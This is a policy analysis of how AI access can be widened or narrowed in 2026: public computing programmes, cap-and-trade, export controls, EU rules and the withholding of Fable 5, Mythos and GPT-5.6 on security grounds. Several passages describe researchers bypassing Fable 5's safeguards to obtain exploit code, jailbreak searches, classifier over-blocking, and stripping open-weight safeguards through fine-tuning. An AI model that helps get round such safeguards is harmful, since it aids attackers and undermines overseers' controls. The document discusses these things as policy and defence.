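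A duty not to discriminate is more practical. It would let the company set its prices but forbid it from refusing customers or charging them more because they compete with it. Even this rule needs exceptions, because a badly written version could abolish student discounts and cheaper plans in poor countries. In the example of price discrimination, a seller that had to charge everyone the same price chose $50 a month, and 300 students lost access.

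### Public computing and public models

Governments can also pay for access directly. America's National AI Research Resource gives researchers computing time, data and models. It began as a pilot in January 2024, a year after a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. India approved its IndiaAI Mission in 2024, with a five-year budget of 103.7 billion rupees (then about $1.25 billion). By late 2025 the mission offered some 38,000 chips at a subsidised rate of about 65 rupees, or 75 cents, an hour.

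The EU runs AI factories, which give start-ups and researchers time on public supercomputers. In February 2025 it also announced a €20 billion fund for gigafactories, much larger sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each.

These sums are large for public research but small by the AI industry's standards. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, or about $109 million a day.

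| Programme | Size | Time Anthropic would take to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| US research resource, as proposed in 2023 | $2.6 billion over six years | 24 days |
| IndiaAI Mission, whole budget | $1.25 billion over five years | 12 days |
| EU gigafactory fund | €20 billion | 6 to 7 months |
| Final training run of Apertus 70B | about $13 million | 3 hours |

The comparison is rough, because the public budgets pay for more than chips and Anthropic's spending includes serving its customers. A more direct comparison is between India's 38,000 chips and the site Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, which has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. Even if every Indian chip were as good as an H100, the national pool would have about 5% of that site's computing power.

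Public computing on this scale can't produce a frontier model, but it has other uses. Suppose a university team needs eight chips for 100 hours to adapt an open-weight model to a local language. At a subsidized rate of 75 cents per chip-hour, the job costs $600, compared with $2,400 at a commercial rate of $3. Without the subsidy, the team might not be able to afford the project.

The last row of the table covers Apertus, Switzerland's public model, which the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, so the larger version, trained on 15 trillion tokens, took roughly 6.3 × 10^24 operations. The $13 million estimate is based on a chip that does 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $3 an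 hour. It excludes salaries, failed experiments and data preparation.

Apertus, an open-weight model funded by Switzerland, is well below the frontier, so it widens access to a fixed level of capability. Its makers published the training data and methods as well as the weights, so if Switzerland stopped funding the project, someone else could build the next version. That makes Apertus better for continuity than an ordinary open-weight model of similar quality.

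A government that wants its researchers to use frontier models could buy them tokens. At $40 per million output tokens, $100 million would give 100,000 researchers 25 million tokens each. This would help them immediately, because the government wouldn't have to build a data centre first. But while chips are scarce, some of those tokens would otherwise have gone to other customers, whereas a public data centre may add to the total supply if it brings new power and chips into use.

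### Trading electricity for access

Countries without a frontier developer may be able to bargain for access with resources that developers need. Leicht proposes that American allies offer sites and cheap electricity for data centres in return for a contractual guarantee that they will always get frontier models. If a company broke the agreement, the country could cut power to the company's expensive data centre, making it useless. If the US government tried to restrict access, the American companies that had invested abroad would lobby against the restrictions.

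How much a country can demand from a company depends on what it offers. A 100-megawatt data centre running all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours, so a discount of 3 cents per kilowatt-hour would save about $26 million a year. Customers pay over $20 million a year for each megawatt of AI computing on three-year contracts, so the same site could bring in more than $2 billion a year. The discount is about 1.3% of that, so a company is unlikely to promise much in return for cheaper electricity alone. A country would have much more bargaining power if it could offer a site that can have power two years sooner than any other.

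The deals governments and companies have announced are vaguer than the one Leicht wants. In July 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate Norway, a planned 230-megawatt data centre, and offered Norwegian start-ups and researchers priority access, but it did not promise a specific quantity of tokens or set a date by which Norway would get new models. In May 2025, the United Arab Emirates agreed to host a one-gigawatt site, but the American chips for it need export licences, so the US government kept some control over the supply.

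A useful guarantee would specify a share of the site's capacity, a price, and how soon after release a new model must be available. It would also have to bind both the developer and the building's owner, which are often different companies, because cutting the power to Amazon's data centre might not hurt a developer that can rent chips elsewhere.

Even a well-written contract protects a country better against a company than against the American government, because a developer has to obey an order from Washington, whatever it has promised abroad. Leicht relies on lobbying to prevent such an order, but Anthropic withdrew Fable and Mythos for a time in 2026 under government directives, despite the revenue it stood to lose. If the country carried out its threat to switch off the data centre, it would also lose its own access. The threat weakens as the chips age, because the company has less to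 lose.

Leicht expects the opposite kind of policy to return in the United States. The proposed GAIN Act would have given American buyers first refusal on American chips, and he thinks a future version might cover tokens.

### Rewarding efficient companies

In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose a market that would reward efficiency, modelled on the markets governments use to limit pollution. Every large AI company would get free allowances for the power it uses in inference. A company could sell any allowances it didn't need, but would pay a heavy penalty if it exceeded them. Training would be exempt because Bornstein and Bedi fear that capping it would harm research.

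The government would calculate each company's allowances as

allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the number of operations the company performs. The benchmark is the power an efficient company needs per operation, and the assistance factor lets the government favour some companies, such as those that use clean energy. If the benchmark and assistance factor are both 1, a company that performs 100 units of computation gets 100 allowances. If its chips need 0.8 units of power for each unit of computation, it uses 80 allowances and can sell the other 20.

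Bornstein and Bedi then prove that companies would use less computation. In their model, a company chooses an amount of computation, x, that balances the quality of its answers against its costs. The loss from imperfect answers is x^(−k), where k describes how quickly more computation improves them, and each unit of computation costs a. The company's best choice is

x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

If it can also sell each unit it doesn't use at a price b, the best choice becomes

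x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

With k = 1 and a = b = 0.01, computation falls from 10 units to about 7.1. That would reduce emissions, but it would give users access to worse answers, because the loss rises from 0.10 to 0.14. The model does not include the possibility that the company invents a method that gives the same answer with less computation, which is the kind of efficiency that would widen access.

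The formula for allowances doesn't reward such a method well either. Suppose the company in the example learns to answer the same questions with half the operations. Its output falls to 50 units, so it gets 50 allowances, uses 40 and has 10 to sell instead of 20. The company would still save on electricity, and if the government based output on an average of past years, the company would have extra allowances for a while. But in the long run the scheme mainly rewards chips that use less power per operation. To reward companies for using less power per answer, regulators would need a benchmark for answers of a given quality, and they would have to decide what counts as equal quality.

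Bornstein and Bedi hope that academics and small companies would earn money by selling allowances, but the scheme covers only companies above a certain size. A university below the threshold would therefore have nothing to sell. A start-up large enough to qualify could benefit if it were more efficient than its rivals.

### Export controls on chips

Export controls are designed to narrow access. The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. It wanted to slow China's development of AI, especially for military use.

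In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing licences to export Nvidia's H200, an older chip, to China case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The change didn't cover the newer Blackwell chips. By November, Washington had restricted Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, which had given them access to chips they couldn't import.

An H200 can read 4.8 terabytes from memory a second. In the earlier example of a model with 50 gigabytes of active weights, it would give a single user up to 96 tokens a second, compared with 160 on Nvidia's B300 and 80 on Huawei's Ascend 950DT. A Chinese company that gets a licence can therefore serve users reasonably well, but needs more chips than an American competitor to do the same work.

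Controls can widen access for other people. When Chinese companies gave up capacity in foreign data centres, other customers could rent it. Bornstein and Bedi also argue that the shortage pushed DeepSeek to develop more efficient models, which it then published for anyone to use. This is probably partly true, though DeepSeek would have had good reason to save money even without controls. Users in China have less access, however, because their providers have fewer chips to serve them.

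### Rules that cost small firms more

Safety and transparency rules can unintentionally narrow access, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed and takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If small suppliers give up, users have fewer to choose from. Bornstein and Bedi cite an estimate that the EU's AI Act costs companies up to $35,000 a year, not counting certification and some other requirements. The top figure is 7% of revenue for a start-up that earns $500,000, and 0.007% for a company that earns $500 million.

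The EU's AI Act exempts open models from some requirements. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models. Developers don't have to do this if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and design, but they must still have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data.

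Many of the strongest open-weight models may not qualify for the exemption. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that restrict use by size or require some commercial users to buy a separate licence. Muse Spark Open and Kimi K3 both require an agreement from large hosts, so they would probably fail this test. The exemption also does not cover models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A model that uses 42 billion parameters per token, as Muse Spark Open does, reaches that threshold after about 40 trillion tokens of training.

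Apertus, trained with about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, stays below the threshold. The exemption therefore mainly helps small developers and public projects, which is sensible because a company like Meta can afford to comply without it. But a public project that tried to get much closer to the frontier would cross the threshold and lose the exemption, with far less money than Meta to meet the extra duties.

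## What can widen access when a model is withheld for security reasons?

Governments and developers also withhold some finished models from people who could pay for them. Lower prices help people who can't afford a model, but not customers who have been refused access. Cheaper computing can even strengthen the case for a restriction, because it makes misuse cheaper. It helps the refused customers only indirectly, by letting another developer build a similar model sooner and offer it on less restrictive terms.

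The main restrictions of 2026 concerned computer security, where a model's ability to find flaws can be used to repair or exploit them.

### From Mythos Preview to GPT-5.6

On 7 April Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations for defensive work through Project Glasswing. The partners included Amazon, Microsoft and Apple, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026). About 50 organisations had access at first, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more on 2 June.

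OpenAI responded in May with Daybreak, which CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* describes as more open but still carefully restricted. Anyone can use GPT-5.5, defenders who pass a check get the same model with fewer refusals, and a smaller group gets GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is better at security work and more permissive.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners. When Fable's stronger safeguards blocked a request, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answered it.

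Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, former White House AI czar David Sacks said the bypass could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. An official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed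 the company's response for a loss of trust. Anthropic replied that weaker public models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. If those tests are right, withdrawing Fable 5 removed very little danger, but Anthropic ran them itself and had much to gain from the result.

On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

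OpenAI avoided a government order by agreeing to delay the public release of GPT‑5.6. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on 26 June, OpenAI said that it would first release the new models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and that it had told the government who they were. The Commerce Department approved a wider release after more testing, according to Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*, and the public got the models on 9 July. The sequence of access resembled the one Leicht had forecast in May, but the public waited about two weeks rather than the months he expected.

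| Restriction | Who had to wait | Dates in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview for selected partners only | The public, until Fable 5 offered a model of the same class with safeguards | 7 April to 9 June | 63 days |
| Export controls on Fable 5 | All users | 12 June to 1 July | 19 days |
| Export controls on Mythos 5 | The American organisations readmitted first | 12 to 26 June | 14 days |
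| Limited preview of GPT-5.6 | Everyone outside a small group | 26 June to 9 July | 13 days |
| Mythos-level security skills without Fable's safeguards | Anyone Anthropic hasn't approved | Since 7 April | Still in force in November, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 |

The delays of two or three weeks were much shorter than the lag of open-weight models, which is at least three months, so a Fable 5 customer who could wait lost less by waiting than by moving permanently to an open model. But nobody knew on 12 June that the controls would last less than three weeks, so a business that depended on the model had to plan for a longer delay.

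### Was access to Fable an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, and a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes two new steps by the Commerce Department, which treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology and treated using the model over the internet as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised that remote use of software isn't an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors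 thought it didn't already have that power.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the military intelligence rule covers a defined list of countries, while the order covered foreigners of every nationality. The department's rules also don't treat showing a foreigner a program's compiled code as an export, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it. This weakens one answer the department might give, that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation.

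Rozenshtein finds the legal basis more plausible. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers might qualify. That argument works best for dangerous answers. To justify cutting off all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't block those answers.

A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. If the department is reading existing law correctly, it can stop any foreign user's access to an American model without a new law.

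### Letting defenders in first

Giving defenders a head start works if they can repair their software before attackers get a similar model. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Its partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and checking, reporting and repairing them had become the slowest part of the work.

Suppose a company finds 500 flaws a month and can repair 200. After six months, it has 1,800 left to fix. A longer head start would mainly add to this backlog unless the company also hired more people or used the model to write repairs, as many Glasswing partners do.

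This approach leaves out most defenders. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced security tools, so its roughly 200 partners are at most about 0.1% of them. OpenAI tries to reach more people through security companies. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) explains that these companies can use GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals in their products, so their customers benefit without using the model directly. A small hospital might get better protection this way, but it can't give the model a task that the product doesn't support.

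Location also affects access. OpenAI has trusted access agreements with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions, but not with poorer countries. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* accepts that there are good reasons for tiers of access, but objects that companies set them case by case, without shared standards or a clear way for people to challenge the tier they are put in.

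### Checking who is asking

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber relaxes some safeguards for defenders who have proved their identity, but still blocks activities such as stealing passwords or deploying malware. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch* reports that since 1 June approved users have needed a login method that resists phishing. This makes it harder for an attacker to steal an approved account.

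Identity checks can reach far more people than a list of chosen partners, but they admit some dishonest applicants and reject some honest ones. Suppose 100,000 people apply and 100 of them plan to misuse the model. If the check rejects 90% of the dishonest applicants and 5% of the honest ones, it admits ten dishonest people and turns away about 5,000 honest ones. The honest people it rejects will probably include many students, freelancers and volunteers, who have no employer to vouch for them. Purpose is harder to verify than identity, since a security tester and a criminal may describe the same job.

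Better checks on users let a provider admit more people, but the records also make it easier for a government to exclude a particular group. If Anthropic had known every user's nationality in June, Americans could have kept Fable 5 while everyone else lost it.

### Blocking only the risky requests

A developer can release a model widely and restrict only part of what it does, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Smaller AI systems called classifiers run alongside the model and screen for dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier release.

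Even an accurate classifier blocks many honest requests, because dangerous ones are rare. If 100 of a million requests are dangerous, and the classifier catches 99% of those and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest, it stops 99 dangerous requests and about 20,000 honest ones. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests, so a programmer would have the frontier model for most work and Opus 4.8 for the rest. That is a small loss for most people, but the blocking can make the frontier model almost useless for someone whose whole job is security, like the Hugging Face staff who couldn't use closed models to analyse an attack.

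Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 partly by accepting more false alarms. Its new classifier blocks the technique Amazon reported, with a success rate of over 99%, but also flags ordinary coding and debugging more often. OpenAI tries to limit the effect of false alarms with a second check. When a classifier suspects a serious violation, GPT-5.6 may pause while a larger model checks the conversation to determine whether to release the answer. Legitimate users may wait longer but are more likely to get a reply.

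The approach depends on the safeguards working. Anthropic thinks no developer can make a model impossible to jailbreak, or trick into giving answers its safeguards should block. It distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one kind of answer, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by 30 June. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, to search for universal jailbreaks of its own models, though such searches can't prove that no weaknesses remain.

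### Removing dangerous knowledge

Classifiers protect a model only while its developer controls the service, because anyone who runs a model with open weights can switch the classifiers off. A developer releasing open weights can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 may show the effect by accident. It does well on general benchmarks but scores far below American frontier models on security tests. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained it mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and agent tasks. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so the training data would contain few answers about them. This is only one possible explanation, and it assumes that the American accusations of distillation against Moonshot are true.

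*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes filtering dangerous material out of training data as one of the most durable safeguards available for open models. In the studies it cites, a dangerous ability was much harder to restore in filtered models than in models whose developers had tried to remove it after training, and the filtered models did equally well on unrelated tasks. But a user can still give a filtered model the missing information in a prompt or let the model search for it. Researchers also can't reliably tell which training material produces which ability.

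Filtering probably works best where the danger lies in specialised facts that most users never need. Computer security is harder, because finding software flaws also depends on general programming skill, which developers want their models to keep. Specialists who legitimately need the removed knowledge lose access to it unless the developer also keeps a complete version for approved users.

### Repairing what a model could attack

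A model does less harm if its likely targets are already secure. Securing those targets is the only approach that could make it safer to release the same model to everyone, including as open weights.

OpenAI's Patch the Planet pays security researchers to work with the maintainers of open-source software, and more than 30 projects have joined. The researchers check each flaw and proposed repair before passing it on, because maintainers already receive thousands of reports, many of them false. A study cited by OpenAI found that fewer than ten people wrote over 90% of the new code in 94% of widely used projects. The first five-day effort found hundreds of possible problems and completed dozens of repairs.

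A fix protects only people who install it, so a clinic whose old equipment nobody updates would be as exposed as before. Other risks need different defences, and Tse and colleagues mention checks by companies that make custom DNA, which could stop a dangerous order whichever model the customer had used.

### The dispute over open weights

The suspension of Fable 5 strengthened the case for open weights, which nobody can withdraw. Moonshot's open model, Kimi K2.7, was one of the models that found the flaws in Amazon's report, so people with an open model could still do that work. Hospitals, companies and governments outside the United States have good reason to want a model that the US government can't switch off.

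The same permanence is the main argument against open models. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours and return it with a new classifier. If someone finds a dangerous use for an open model, its developer can't recall the copies, see who is using them or make anyone install a correction. Researchers have repeatedly removed open models' safeguards with a small amount of extra training, and anyone who does so can share the result widely. Closed models can also be misused. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model in an operation against about thirty targets in late 2025.

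The American debate sharpened in the summer of 2026. Tech Brew's *Anthropic’s top models are back* reports that Fable 5 returned just as a Chinese model matched a leading American one on important security benchmarks. Four members of the House of Representatives wrote to the Commerce Department to ask whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability that had led to the order against Anthropic. According to Forkast, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July, a week before the deadline for a new White House framework on advanced AI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build the model.

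The Decoder quotes a warning that open models' growing cyber capabilities create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse." Kimi K3 did poorly on security tests, which limits the danger today, but an open model that crosses a dangerous threshold stays available however the gap changes later. Nvidia announced an industry alliance in late July to support open and secure AI. Tse and colleagues cite it for the argument that defenders benefit from models they can inspect and run themselves.

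American restrictions also have limited reach. The US government can forbid an American company to publish a model's weights, but it can't withdraw a Chinese model that people around the world have already copied. A ban that covers only American releases could leave users with the same risk and fewer suppliers.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting a model without offering a supervised alternative moves the risk instead of reducing it, because people turn to unofficial copies, foreign cloud services or providers with weaker rules, where regulators see less. Restriction hurts countries without chips most. Only 30 countries have public cloud regions with the processors AI needs, so many others can get a model of their own only by adapting one someone else trained.

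The argument about dependence is strong, but the evidence that risk moves elsewhere is mostly indirect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using forbidden AI tools. Both are examples of people evading other kinds of restriction, so they don't establish how many would-be attackers a ban on new open weights would stop.

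Gomes proposes moving the controls into the chips. A chip could produce a verifiable record of what it runs and block very large jobs that lack one, under rules set by an international body. This would allow open models while keeping some supervision. But millions of existing chips lack these features, and governments could use the records to monitor lawful users. Because the plan depends on future hardware, developers can't use it to decide which models to release now.

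Tse and colleagues offer a procedure that developers can use today to decide whether to publish a model's weights. They wrote it for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, which publishes open-weight models and so has a stake in how people judge them. A developer first estimates what a skilled attacker could make the model do after removing its safeguards, then compares that with what other available tools allow. The developer publishes the weights if the added risk is low, restricts or stages the release if it is moderate, and withholds the model if it is unacceptable. The limits on added risk should be stricter than for a closed model, because publishing weights is irreversible.

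Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Security partners tested it first, then Z.ai widened access through an API, and it released the weights once the safety evaluations were complete. Users waited longer but ended up with a model that nobody could withdraw. Tse and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison with existing tools. If each new model is only slightly riskier than the one before, a series of acceptable releases can add up to an unacceptable total risk.

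### Who decides when a restriction ends?

The House members also asked the Commerce Department what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted, how long this would take and who would decide. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) dates the letter to 18 June, when Fable 5 had been unavailable for six days. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies hadn't formally reviewed the order and didn't need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

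An agreed measure of danger would make decisions to withhold a model easier to challenge. Anthropic and several partners are drafting one for jailbreaks. Their draft rates a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would score very low on the first point. The scores would carry little weight unless an independent evaluator assigned them.

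Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) asks for a transparent process set out in law. Rozenshtein wants Congress to write the standards. The EU's AI Act already sets out publicly when officials may demand information about a model or test it. But the American executive order of 2 June uses a classified threshold to decide which models the government should see before release, so outsiders can't tell whether officials apply it consistently.

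An end date on restrictions would help even if the standards for imposing them stayed vague. If a restriction expired after 30 days unless officials renewed it with reasons, users would know how long to plan for, and the government would have to look at the evidence again. Urgent cases could still start with a secret order.

The timing of reviews matters because frontier models are replaced quickly. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 after about three months, and the 19-day suspension took up roughly a fifth of that time. The June executive order asks companies to voluntarily submit their strongest models 30 days before release, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. That review could use up a third of a three-month life if it starts only when the model is ready, but it may cause no delay if it runs alongside the developer's own tests.

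Long restrictions could also reduce the supply of computing power. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted by Willison, points out that companies are building data centres for a worldwide market. If only a hundred approved companies could buy the best models, developers would have much less reason to build those data centres.
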